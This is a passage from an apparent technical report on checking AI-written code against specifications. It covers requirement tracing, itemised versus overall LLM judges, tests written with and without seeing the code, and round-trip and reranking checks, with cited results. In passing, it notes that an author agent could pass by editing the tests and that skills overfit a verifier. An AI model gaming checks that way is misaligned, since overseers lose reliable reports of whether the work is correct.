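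| Dataset | Pieces of code | Best baseline (F1) | R2Code (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTrust | 1,818 | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| eTour | 1,337 | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| SMOS | 1,220 | 66.6% | 72.0% |
| eANCI | 316 | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| RETRO.NET | 118 | 65.8% | 71.3% |

The best baseline on iTrust, a medical system, was a model given code found by a search. A standard keyword search alone scored 61.6%. R2Code missed about three in ten of the true links on iTrust, and about a quarter of the links it proposed were wrong. A reviewer relying on these links would often judge a requirement without seeing all the relevant code. This is less of a problem when the artifact is a short change that the model can read in full.

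The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its cost figures list 1,156 correct links for R2Code on iTrust, which has only 1,156 links in total, so recall would be 100% instead of the reported 70.5%. Removing the component that scores the matching parts gives the same precision, recall and F1 as the baseline to four decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence. The gains of 3.5 to 5.5 points therefore need independent confirmation.

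The results in *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show how large the gap between finding and judging can be. TraceDev is a team of agents that writes programs from use cases (structured descriptions of how a user and a system interact). One agent links each part of the use case to the design and each part of the design to the code. If a link is missing, the agent sends the design or code back for repair, up to three times.

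Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and MetaGPT, two other agent teams, on 125 use cases from eTour and SMOS. They had a model write 2,141 test cases from the use cases and the original code. A model then read each new program and judged whether it implemented the behaviour in each test case. Where it said yes, the researchers ran the test. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the programs:

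| Dataset | System | Judged implemented | Passed when run | Share of those judged implemented that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | TraceDev | 71.7% | 53.6% | 75% |
| | ChatDev | 47.3% | 23.4% | 49% |
| | MetaGPT | 41.0% | 18.7% | 46% |
| SMOS | TraceDev | 70.1% | 56.8% | 81% |
| | ChatDev | 42.5% | 24.7% | 58% |
| | MetaGPT | 37.4% | 12.9% | 34% |

Even for TraceDev, about a fifth to a quarter of the behaviours the model judged present failed when run. Some of these failures may be unfair, because the tests came partly from the original code, and a program that differs from that code can still satisfy the use case. Still, a reviewer that can run the code should do so before it returns "met".

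TraceDev differs from competing systems in more than its links, so removing one agent at a time gives better evidence of the links' effect. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on eTour, removing the agent that keeps the links cut the share judged implemented from 54.8% to 39.9%. Removing the agent that runs tests cut the share that passed from 47.2% to 13.9%. This suggests that links help prevent omissions and that running the code catches faulty implementations.

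### Links that a program can check

A program's author can also write the links to requirements into the code. Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for 20 tasks and GLM-5-turbo for 50, with a requirement number beside every significant line. A simple script then flagged any number that wasn't in the specification. Panda planted functions, imports and other additions that nobody had asked for, and the script caught 86.4% of them in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's. It raised no false alarms in 210 checks of correct programs.

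Those figures are weak evidence of how well the script would catch real additions, because Panda's planted lines were meant to cite invented numbers such as REQ-099.1.1, which the script can hardly miss. It missed the lines that had no citation. An author that adds a newsletter sign-up unasked would probably cite a real requirement or nothing, since it would have little reason to invent a number. The script would also accept a citation of R1 beside the shop's order date, because R1 exists.

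The citations didn't affect correctness in Panda's tests, since every version passed with or without them. But they made separate attempts at the same task less alike. On a scale where identical programs score 1, similarity fell from 0.745 to 0.535 for Claude and from 0.644 to 0.510 for GLM.

Schlathölter's proposed system, ReqToCode, uses the compiler instead of a script. ReqToCode reads the official list of requirements and generates a named constant for each one. Developers refer to that constant in the code that implements the requirement and in the tests that verify it. If somebody withdraws a requirement, the compiler first warns about every place that still refers to its constant. Once the constant is gone, the program won't compile until developers deal with those references.

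The system can also list requirements that no code or test refers to, which would expose the shop's missing R3 if the author used the constants honestly. If a requirement changed more recently than its code, the system flags the pair for review. The shop's program may need an extra tool, though, because it is in Python, which doesn't check names before running.

Schlathölter says the compiler guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". It also can't detect code that implements a requirement without referring to it. Schlathölter uses the system to develop itself, but reports no measurements of how well it works. He also suggests an arrangement that would suit a specification-only reviewer, in which the compiler keeps the links valid and a model judges only whether each linked piece of code plausibly meets its requirement.

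### Itemised and overall verdicts

A direct comparison would give one model the same code and specification, ask for an overall verdict in one condition and a verdict on each requirement in the other, and count false acceptances and false rejections in both. No published experiment seems to have done this. Jin and Chen's 2025 test of the obligations prompt comes close, but it used only correct programs.

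*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared itemised scoring with a single overall score on 500 real software problems. An author model made 16 attempts at each problem. For the itemised scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote a list of criteria, GPT-5 marked each criterion as met or not, and the score was the weighted share met. For the overall scoring, GPT-5 gave each attempt a single score. Neither reviewer saw the development history.

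Choosing the attempt with the highest itemised score solved 40.6% of the problems for one author model and 54.2% for another, compared with 37.1% and 50.2% using the single score. However, Claude had studied the project before writing the criteria, while the single-score reviewer saw only the problem and the attempt, so the gain could come from that extra knowledge. Choosing the best of 16 attempts is also easier in one respect than deciding whether to accept a single attempt, because the reviewer doesn't need a threshold for acceptance.

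The cleanest comparison concerns answers to questions instead of code. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models compare an answer with a reference answer and say whether it was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. The models gave an overall verdict, or first split up the answer, the reference or both. On a dataset where half of the answers were incomplete, their accuracy was:

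| What the model split up | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

In a code review, the specification corresponds to the reference and the code to the answer. Splitting the specification is forward tracing, and it gives the reviewer a list to check the code against, so omissions show up. Splitting the code is closer to backward tracing, which can miss omissions because every line of an incomplete program may have a good reason to be there. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites Zhang's work as evidence that fine splitting hides omissions, but these results show that only for splitting the answer. Splitting both at once worked less well than splitting the reference alone, so it may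 be better to trace forward and backward in separate passes.

Zhang's incomplete answers contained only the first half of a known list, which suits an itemised check very well. When a model wrote the answers, the approach that split the reference marked most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete. Nobody had verified that those answers were complete, so the rejections may have been correct, but an itemised code reviewer might also reject more good work.

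Part of the benefit may come from stating the requirements, whether or not they are checked one at a time. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models checked written reports against the same six hand-written criteria, presented as either a checklist or a paragraph. They passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the checklist and 97.9% with the paragraph, and caught every flawed report both ways. Without any criteria, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding. With a checklist of twelve generated criteria, it passed only 4.2% of the correct reports. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging criteria one at a time with judging them together, and accuracy clearly differed in only four combinations of model and dataset.

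### What falls between the rows

Every row of the table can be marked "met" while the program is still wrong. Suppose the shop adds R4, which requires it to refund the difference when a customer exchanges an item for a cheaper one. A customer pays €60 for a jacket, exchanges it for a €40 one and receives €20. A week later the customer returns the second jacket, and the code for R2 looks up the amount paid on the order and refunds €60. Each piece of code meets its own requirement, but the shop has paid out €80 on a €60 sale. A reviewer could find this error by working through whole cases that involve several requirements.

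Properties of the whole system, such as speed or security, are also hard to tie to particular lines of code. One requirement at NIO was that a car's WiFi hotspot should switch off when the system was "not in use". The code checked only for local inactivity, and the second agent detected that it ignored the rest of the system. Zhou and colleagues treated this as a defect in the requirement, because nobody had defined "not in use" precisely enough to determine what the code should check.

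The model can also miss a requirement when it splits the text. At NIO, the first agent sometimes extracted different rules from the same document, even at the setting meant to make its output most consistent. Zhou and colleagues therefore combined up to three runs, but they didn't measure how many rules were still missing. A missed requirement has no row, so the finished table looks complete, just as it does when nobody wrote the requirement down. A simple safeguard for requirements that were in the text would be to make the model assign every sentence of the specification either to a row or to a list of omitted sentences, with a reason for each omission.

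Splitting a specification into separate requirements can also add requirements it doesn't contain. When an attempt passed the official tests but scored poorly on Raghavendra and colleagues' criteria, GPT-5 judged 46% of the failed criteria to be of little use, for instance because they were redundant or demanded one particular fix. A reviewer can guard against this by quoting the sentence of the specification that each row is based on.

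Adding up the rows can mislead too. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) includes a student's Java method that human graders gave eight marks out of nine. Its one faulty step creates a list in a way that Java doesn't allow, so the method wouldn't compile. Eight may be a fair mark for a student, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept the code should fail it.

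## Are tests better when their writer has never seen the code?

Language models write better tests for faulty code when they haven't seen it, at least for short programs. In the most direct experiment, from July 2026, models detected about 25% of faults when they wrote tests from the task description alone, and about 14% when they wrote them after seeing the faulty code. Both figures are low. A writer who hasn't seen the code also makes other mistakes, such as calling a function by the wrong name or expecting the wrong result.

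### The test-oracle problem

To test a program, somebody has to choose an input and decide what the program should do with it. Software can choose inputs fairly easily, but deciding on the correct result is much harder. Engineers call this difficulty the *test-oracle problem*. The specification may be vague about the case, or working out the answer may take as much effort as writing the program did.

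A test writer who has the code can take a shortcut by running it and recording what it returns as the expected result. Such a test passes on the current code whether or not the code is right. Older test generators such as EvoSuite are designed to work this way, because their purpose is to detect later changes, on the assumption that the present behaviour is correct. A language model that sees the code may do the same without being asked, because the code is the most detailed description it has of what the program should do.

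Here are two tests of the shop's returns program. Both use the earlier example of a return requested 26 days after delivery and 35 days after the order, this time for a jacket that sold at its full price of €80.

```python
order = Order(order_date=date(2026, 3, 1),
              delivery_date=date(2026, 3, 10),
              list_price=80, amount_paid=80)
request_date = date(2026, 4, 5)

def test_written_from_requirements():
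    assert handle_return(order, request_date) == 80

def test_written_from_code():
    assert handle_return(order, request_date) is None
```

The writer of the first test used R1 and R2, which require the shop to accept the return and refund €80. The code returns `None`, so the test fails and exposes the fault.

The writer of the second test read the code, counted 35 days from the order date and concluded that the shop should refuse. This test passes. If somebody later corrects the date, the first test will pass and the second will fail, making the corrected program look broken.

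### Cleanroom and AgentCoder

Engineers separated testing from programming long before language models existed. In Cleanroom, a method Harlan Mills and his colleagues developed at IBM, programmers didn't run their own code. They checked it by reasoning about it, then handed it to separate testers, who based their test cases on the specification and on how people would probably use the software.

Selby, Basili and Baker had 15 three-person teams build the same system (*Cleanroom Software Development*, 1987). Ten teams used Cleanroom and five used a more conventional method. The Cleanroom teams' products met the requirements more completely and passed a larger share of tests based on expected use. All ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled intermediate delivery, compared with two of the other five.

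This is good evidence for Cleanroom as a whole, considering the small number of teams. It is weaker evidence about the testers, because the two methods also differed in how the programmers worked. Perhaps the programmers were more careful when they couldn't run their code.

AgentCoder, a 2023 system by Huang and colleagues, separated language models in a similar way. One agent wrote the program, a second designed tests from the task description without seeing the program, and a third ran the tests and sent failures back to the first. The models it used are several generations old, so newer experiments are a better guide to how much the separation helps.

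### Writing tests before or after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests written by models that had seen the code with tests written by models that hadn't. Five models each wrote ten programs for every task in three public sets of Python problems. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and then, for each task, chose the fault that was hardest to detect.

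The models then wrote tests under several conditions. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. The table shows how many percentage points lower the detection rate was than when the models were given only the task description.

| Model | Description and code in a fresh session | Same session in which the model wrote the code |
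|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All ten differences are statistically significant. The last column averages 12.7 points, although the paper gives 11.7, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

The two columns are very similar, so a fresh session helped little when it included the code. A specification-only reviewer that reads the code before writing its tests probably loses much of the benefit of separation. It would do better to write the tests first or get them from a separate model. However, the same-session condition contained only the request and the program, so the effect of a long development history wasn't tested.

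The models made little use of the description once they had the code. Adding the description raised their fault detection rate by an average of only 1.9 points over the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model.

More elaborate prompts didn't solve the problem either. Konstantinou and colleagues asked models that had the code to summarise it first, to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a series of questions. With each approach, the tests detected on average 13 to 16 points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. With the checking questions, Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still detected fewer faults.

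The models that saw the code seem to have erred mainly in the expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test *triggered* a fault, meaning that its input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. Models that had seen the code often found a revealing input but then gave the wrong expected result for it.

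The description didn't have to be very good. On one benchmark, the researchers repeated the test with three deliberately weakened versions of each description. Models given only a weakened description still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than models given the original description and the code. The benchmark consists of simple, widely published exercises, so a model can probably guess what a vague description means. It would have a harder time guessing a particular shop's rules on returns.

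The experiment showed that hiding the code increases detection, but it didn't measure how many false rejections come with it, because every program under test was faulty. A test that failed on both the faulty and the correct program didn't count as a detection, but it didn't count against the model either. In practice, such a test would make a reviewer reject correct code.

### Tests that protect a fault

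A test with the wrong expected result can cause trouble long after it is written. Projects keep *regression tests* to check that later changes don't break existing behaviour. Tools that generate these tests usually keep only those that pass on the current code, and repair or discard the rest, including any that fail because the code is faulty.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but a model could detect when given both versions of the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests from the old code and the faulty new code, with up to six attempts to make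 each test pass.

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on faulty code, failed on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Failed on faulty code, passed on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Charoosaei and colleagues call the tests in the first row *fault-enforcing*. They were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. For instance, one fault planted in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error.

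Part of this imbalance comes from the rule that tests must pass. A test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault, and the few revealing tests in the table exist only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six attempts, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. The study had no group of tests written from the specification alone, so it can't separate the effect of this rule from the effect of seeing the code.

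The researchers then put each fault into newer versions of the project, up to 49 pull requests later. By the end, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others no longer did so because developers had rewritten the code containing the fault. The projects' own tests exposed the fault at some point in 36% of cases for SciPy, but only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

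This persistence is not very surprising, because the faults were artificial. No user could complain about them and no developer was trying to fix them, so the code stayed the same and the tests kept passing. The problem comes when somebody finds the fault, corrects it, and sees a test fail, because they then have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

Charoosaei and colleagues advise developers to check expected values against the specification or the description of the change. They also suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing it until it passes. The second suggestion would be particularly useful in an agent team, where an author agent may be able to get a passing result simply by editing the tests.

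### Hiding the code while choosing the expected result

If models that see the code choose good inputs but write the wrong expected outputs, one remedy is to keep the inputs and have the expected outputs rewritten without access to the code. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, using 6,066 difficult faults in programs written by the same five models. The original tests triggered roughly a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

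The researchers took the inputs that had triggered a fault, removed the expected results, and asked a model to supply new ones from the task description. The table shows the detection rates on BigCodeBench, the largest of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Original expected results | New expected results, code hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
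| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.3% | 7.4% |

The average gain across all combinations of model and benchmark was between six and seven points. Even after its large improvement, GPT-5 mini missed most of the faults. Its inputs triggered 77% of them, but it failed to detect nearly two thirds of those it triggered.

One reason to be cautious about these gains is that the researchers found the revealing inputs by comparing each faulty program with a correct one, and a real test writer doesn't have a correct version to compare against.

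Second, the gains appeared only in test suites selected with *mutation testing*, which makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests detect them. In suites selected for how many lines or branches of the code they ran, the detection rates before and after are identical. Hamidi and colleagues explain that they changed only the expected results, not the inputs, but they did the same in the mutation-selected suites. One of the suites with no gain had triggered 80% of the faults, so better expected results could have helped a lot. This part of the analysis may contain an error, and the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

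### Expected results from business requirements

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, measured how often models get the expected result right. They used ten real bugs in the Java library Lang, taken from a standard collection of bugs. For each one, they compared the code before and after the repair and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the corrected behaviour. Five models then turned the requirement into a small program that gives the expected result for any input. The models never saw the library's code or any examples.

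The researchers wrote a reference version of each program and compared the results. Average accuracy was 89% for DeepSeek-V3, 87% for Llama-3, 84% for Qwen-3, 71% for Gemma-3n and 66% for Mistral-7B. Every model got one bug about time zones completely right, but all did poorly on another in which the correct type of number depends on how many digits the input has.

The requirements were probably clearer than most, because Ma and Eisty already knew from the repair which behaviour mattered. Even their reference programs gave different results from the library in about 4% of cases. They describe the study as a pilot, and ten bugs from one library are too few for a general estimate.

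Still, 89% is less reassuring than it looks when a reviewer runs many tests. Suppose a model writes ten tests and each expected result has an 89% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

About two suites in three would then contain at least one test that a correct program fails. In practice, errors would cluster in the tests for difficult requirements, so more suites would have no errors and some would have several. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't reject a program over one failed test until somebody has checked the expected result.

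### A verifier that sees the output but not the code

In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) hid the implementation from the test writer but let it see the implementation's output. Their system, OpenSkill, creates *skills*, files of instructions and scripts that help an agent with a particular task. OpenSkill has no official tests to learn from while creating them, so a separate verifier writes tests.

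The verifier is a fresh session that can read the task, the input files and the output files, but not the creator's conversation, reasoning or code. It calculates expected values from the inputs or takes them from facts that another model has found online, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. Any failures go back to the creator, which revises the skill and tries again, normally up to three times.

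This separation is weaker than hiding both the code and its output. If an output file has 1,204 rows, a verifier could write a test that expects 1,204 rows without checking whether that number is correct. Yan and colleagues guard against this by telling the verifier to work out the values independently. The verifier also shares a computing environment with the creator, and the separation relies on sessions and prompts rather than blocked file access.

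The paper compares the verifier's final verdicts with the official tests on 84 tasks. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the results are:

| | Official tests: success | Official tests: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed the work | 33 | 25 |
| Verifier failed the work | 8 | 18 |

The verifier wrongly accepted 25 of the 43 failures (58%) and wrongly rejected 8 of the 41 successes (20%). Its verdicts matched the official tests 61% of the time, compared with 51% for a verifier that rejected everything. Such verdicts are useful to an author as feedback but too unreliable for deciding whether to accept work.

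The verifier's tests generally covered the right things. Claude Opus 4.6 compared them with the official tests on 15 tasks and judged that they addressed 120 of the 135 things the official tests checked. But a test can address the right thing and still be too shallow. In 11 of the 25 false acceptances, the output was only partly correct, such as a properly formatted file with the wrong numbers in it. In another 12, the work passed most of the official tests but failed a few. In the last two, the verifier's tests missed the correct behaviour entirely.

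Of the eight false rejections, three came from tests that were too strict. The other five happened because the verifier didn't produce or run working tests, mostly on unusual tasks such as repairing a build system. A system that treated "the tests didn't run" as a separate result would have avoided those five.

On a social reasoning benchmark, adding the verifier's feedback raised the average score from 74.5% to 80.8%, and adding online research as well raised it to 82.7%. Allowing more rounds of revision lowered the score, to 79.9% with a limit of five and 78.0% with a limit of ten. Yan and colleagues think the skills had begun to fit the verifier's tests at the expense of the real task. They didn't try a verifier that could see the code, so their results can't show whether hiding the code helped.

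### What the test writer needs to know

A test writer can't work from the shop's three requirements alone. None of them mentions `handle_return`, so the writer might reasonably call `process_return(order_id)` instead. Every test would then crash before checking a refund or a date, and a correct program would fail as well as the faulty one.

All the experiments gave the test writer some help with this. Ma and Eisty supplied the names of the package and class, the type of result, and the method's signature, which lists its name and inputs. Konstantinou and colleagues let models repair tests that wouldn't compile, but not tests that the program failed. That seems a sensible rule for any team, since it lets the writer fix wrong names without giving them a reason to change the expected result.

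For the returns program, the test writer would need:

- the file and name of the function, and the inputs it takes
- every field in an order record, with its meaning and currency
- how the function reports an accepted or refused return
- where the program stores refusals and in what form

The last item lets the writer test R3. The third matters because the author's program produces an amount of money for an accepted return and `None` for a refused one, a convention that isn't in the requirements. If the author invented it, somebody should approve it before the tests depend on it. A test shouldn't fail a program for choosing a different convention that the specification allows.

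The list of fields should come from the shop's own definition of an order. If a tool builds it from the author's code, it will contain only `order_date` and `list_price`, because those are the only fields the code uses. A test writer who doesn't know that orders have a delivery date will probably count from the order date too, repeating the author's mistake without seeing the code. Comments and default values can also reveal the author's choices, so the interface description should leave them out unless they are part of the specification.

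The simplest way to avoid these leaks is to settle the interface before anyone writes the program and give the same description of it to the author and the test writer. This isn't always possible when the code already exists. In that case, a person or a third agent can prepare the description and check it against the data the shop holds.

When a test fails, the reviewer also needs to know why. A missing function suggests a problem with the interface, while a wrong amount could be a fault in either the program or the test. It helps if each test quotes the requirement behind its expected result and shows the calculation. For the jacket, the test would quote R1 and show how 26 days since delivery leads to a refund of €80. Anyone can check that in a few seconds without reading the code.

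### When to look at the code

A test writer who works only from the requirements won't know about special cases inside the program. Suppose the code's author adds a branch that converts refunds for customers who paid in dollars, and gets the conversion backwards. The requirements don't mention currencies, so the test writer would probably try only euros. Somebody who had read the code would know that the branch needed a test.

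In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment on short programs, tests written from the description alone ran between 96% and 99% of the lines in the code, about the same as tests by models that had seen it. But a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, and the description-only tests often triggered fewer faults. The gap could be much larger in a program with thousands of lines and many rarely used branches.

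A second round can use the code to choose inputs while still taking the expected results from the specification:

1. The first writer produces tests from the requirements and the interface, and the team investigates any failures.
2. A second reader goes through the code, looks for branches that the tests didn't reach, and lists inputs that would reach them.
3. The first writer, who still hasn't seen the code, supplies the expected result for each input.

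The second reader would pass along the customer's order, paid in dollars, without explaining how the program converts the payment. R2 requires a refund of the amount paid, so the first writer would expect the same number of dollars back. If the requirements didn't settle what should happen for some input, the question would go to a person.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. Hamidi and colleagues came closest when they kept inputs that revealed a fault and had a model write new expected results from the description. Their results were mixed, which is a reason not to expect too much from the procedure. The second round also takes more work, so it makes most sense when the program is large or the first tests leave many branches unexecuted.

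Tests based on what the code currently does are also useful. Once the shop has checked and accepted the returns program, a developer may want to reorganise the code without changing any results. Tests that record the current results are an easy way to detect accidental changes. If nobody has checked the program first, the same tests could preserve the wrong return date for years.

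## Can code be checked by reconstructing the instruction it answers?

A reviewer that has just read the specification may see the specified behaviour in code that lacks it. One remedy is to split the review between two models. The first sees only the code and writes down the task the code seems to solve. The second compares this description with the real instruction. This is called a *round-trip check* because it goes from instruction to code and back. It catches some errors that a single reviewer misses, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether it works better than showing one model both the code and the instruction.

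### Describing the shop's code

Suppose somebody deletes the comment from the shop's returns program and asks a model to describe what is left. It might write:

> Refund the order's list price if the customer asks within 30 days of the order date. Otherwise, return nothing.

The second model can find all three faults by comparing this description with the requirements, without reading any code. R1 counts from delivery instead of the order date, R2 requires a refund of the amount paid, and the description doesn't mention the record that R3 requires.

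With the comment left in, the model might write:

> Refund the order's list price if the customer asks within 30 days of the order date, as agreed with operations. Otherwise, return nothing.

The faults under R2 and R3 are as clear as before, but the second model may now treat the order date as an approved exception to R1. The describing model has no specification to check the author's comment against, so it is safer to remove comments first.

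The level of detail matters at least as much. "Refund customers who return goods within the 30-day window" is also a fair summary of the code, but it would hide the first two faults, and a lenient comparison might miss the third.

### Scoring programs in both directions

A model can also do the comparison numerically, without writing a description. Language models assign a probability to any text, so a model can estimate how likely the real instruction would be if it had only the program to go on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, used this idea to choose among several programs written for the same instruction. For an instruction x and a program y, the score is:

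log p(y|x) + log p(x|y)

The first term, the "coder" score, measures the probability of the program given the instruction, and the second, the "reviewer" score, measures the probability of the instruction given the program. Both scores are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero means a higher probability.

The coder score alone tends to favour generic programs, which are common whatever the task. Bayes' rule shows how the reviewer score corrects for this:

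p(x|y) = p(y|x) × p(x) / p(y)

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

Substituting this into the score gives:

score = 2 log p(y|x) − log p(y) + log p(x)

Every candidate program answers the same instruction, so log p(x) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the order. The method therefore ranks programs by 2 log p(y|x) − log p(y). A program the model would be likely to write without any instruction has a high p(y), which lowers its score.

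For example, suppose one candidate for the shop's program refuses every return with a single line, and another implements all three requirements:

| Program | Coder score | Reviewer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | −4 | −30 | −34 |
| Specific | −9 | −12 | −21 |

The trivial program's coder score is 5 points higher, which means it is about 150 times as probable as the specific program by that measure. But almost nobody could guess the shop's requirements from the trivial program, so the specific program scores 13 points higher overall.

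The other form of the score gives the specific program the same lead. If log p(x) is −40, Bayes' rule gives a log p(y) of −14 for the trivial program and −37 for the specific one. Their scores are 2 × (−4) + 14 = 6 and 2 × (−9) + 37 = 19. In practice the two forms would agree only roughly, because the coder and reviewer scores come from separate prompts and may not satisfy Bayes' rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with eight models on six datasets and reported improvements of up to 17 percentage points over the coder score alone. Later results were less consistent. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) reports that on the HumanEval tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method chose a correct program 66.9% of the time with OpenAI's Codex, compared with 37.1% for a random choice. With WizardCoder-15B and StarCoder, it did slightly worse than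 having the model write one program by choosing the most likely token at each step.

Length also complicates the comparison, since a longer text usually has a lower total probability. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) gives a version that divides each term by the length of its text and puts adjustable weights on the two terms.

### Comparing each program with its rivals

The reviewer score doesn't always outweigh the coder score's bias toward generic code. *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to multiply the first even number in a list by the first odd one. One candidate program did this, while another just multiplied two inputs named `even` and `odd`. The reviewer score was 10.7 points higher for the correct program, but the coder score was 13.6 points higher for the generic one, so Coder-Reviewer reranking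 chose the wrong program.

Their method, CodeRSA, compares candidates in pairs. A model writes ten programs for the instruction and then describes what each one does. For programs A and B, the method calculates:

margin = [log p(A | instruction) − log p(A | description of B)] − [log p(B | instruction) − log p(B | description of A)]

The first bracket measures how much better the real instruction predicts A than the description of B does, and the second does the same with A and B swapped. A generic program tends to do badly in these comparisons because descriptions of the other programs also predict it fairly well. A program's final score combines the share of comparisons it wins with its average log probability under the instruction and all ten descriptions. In the example, the correct program won all nine of its comparisons and the generic one won four.

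Cao and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks. CodeRSA beat Coder-Reviewer reranking in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.5 to 13.9 points, and had the best average accuracy of any method tested in ten of them. The largest gain is a little misleading, because Coder-Reviewer reranking did worse than a random choice in that combination. The researchers repeated each combination with five sets of candidates, and CodeRSA's lead over Coder-Reviewer reranking was statistically significant in only 27 of the 60 comparisons. In one timing test, CodeRSA took 3.16 seconds per problem and Coder-Reviewer reranking took 0.42.

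Both methods choose the best of several programs, but even the best one may be wrong. On the hardest benchmark, a reviewer that accepted CodeRSA's choice among programs written by Llama-3-8B would have been right only 20% of the time.

### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gives a verdict on a single program. The system requires three accounts of what the program does: the code, a *docstring* (a short description in ordinary language) and formal *annotations*, which state in logic what must be true before and after the program runs. It checks each pair in both directions and accepts the program only if all six checks pass.

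In one check, a verification tool for the programming language Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three accounts from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. For code, Clover runs both versions on five inputs. For annotations, it has Dafny try to prove that the two sets are equivalent. For docstrings, it asks GPT-4 whether the two describe the same behaviour.

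Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. This table shows the results when every check had up to ten attempts and passed if any attempt succeeded. The last four columns each show the number of rejections out of 60.

| Check | Correct programs accepted | Wrong docstring | Weak annotations | Weak docstring and annotations | Wrong code and annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
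| Proof that code satisfies annotations | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New code from annotations | 57 | 3 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| New annotations from docstring | 53 | 54 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| New docstring from annotations | 60 | 34 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
| New docstring from code | 60 | 54 | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| New code from docstring | 56 | 37 | 4 | 18 | 55 |
| All six together | 52 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs and none of the 240 faulty variants. With only one attempt per check, it accepted 75% of the correct programs and still no faulty ones.

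The last column matters most to a specification-only reviewer because it covers cases where the docstring is right and the code is wrong. Writing a new docstring from the code and comparing it with the original caught 40 of the 60 errors. Writing a new program from the docstring and running both programs caught 55, but it also rejected four correct programs, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. A second implementation may therefore be a better check than a description if the reviewer can run code.

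Sun and colleagues say their docstring comparison "skews towards acceptance" because GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information unless the texts contradicted each other. Retrying until something matches makes this worse. The description check caught 43 of the 60 wrong programs with one attempt, but 40 with retries.

The perfect rejection rate is encouraging, but it comes from short programs whose docstrings specified a unique result for every input. When Sun and colleagues tried 50 programs from another dataset, 17 were outside Clover's scope. Among the other 33, Clover accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs and rejected all six faulty ones. Most software projects also lack formal annotations, which leaves only the two checks between code and docstring.

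### Round trips against direct comparison

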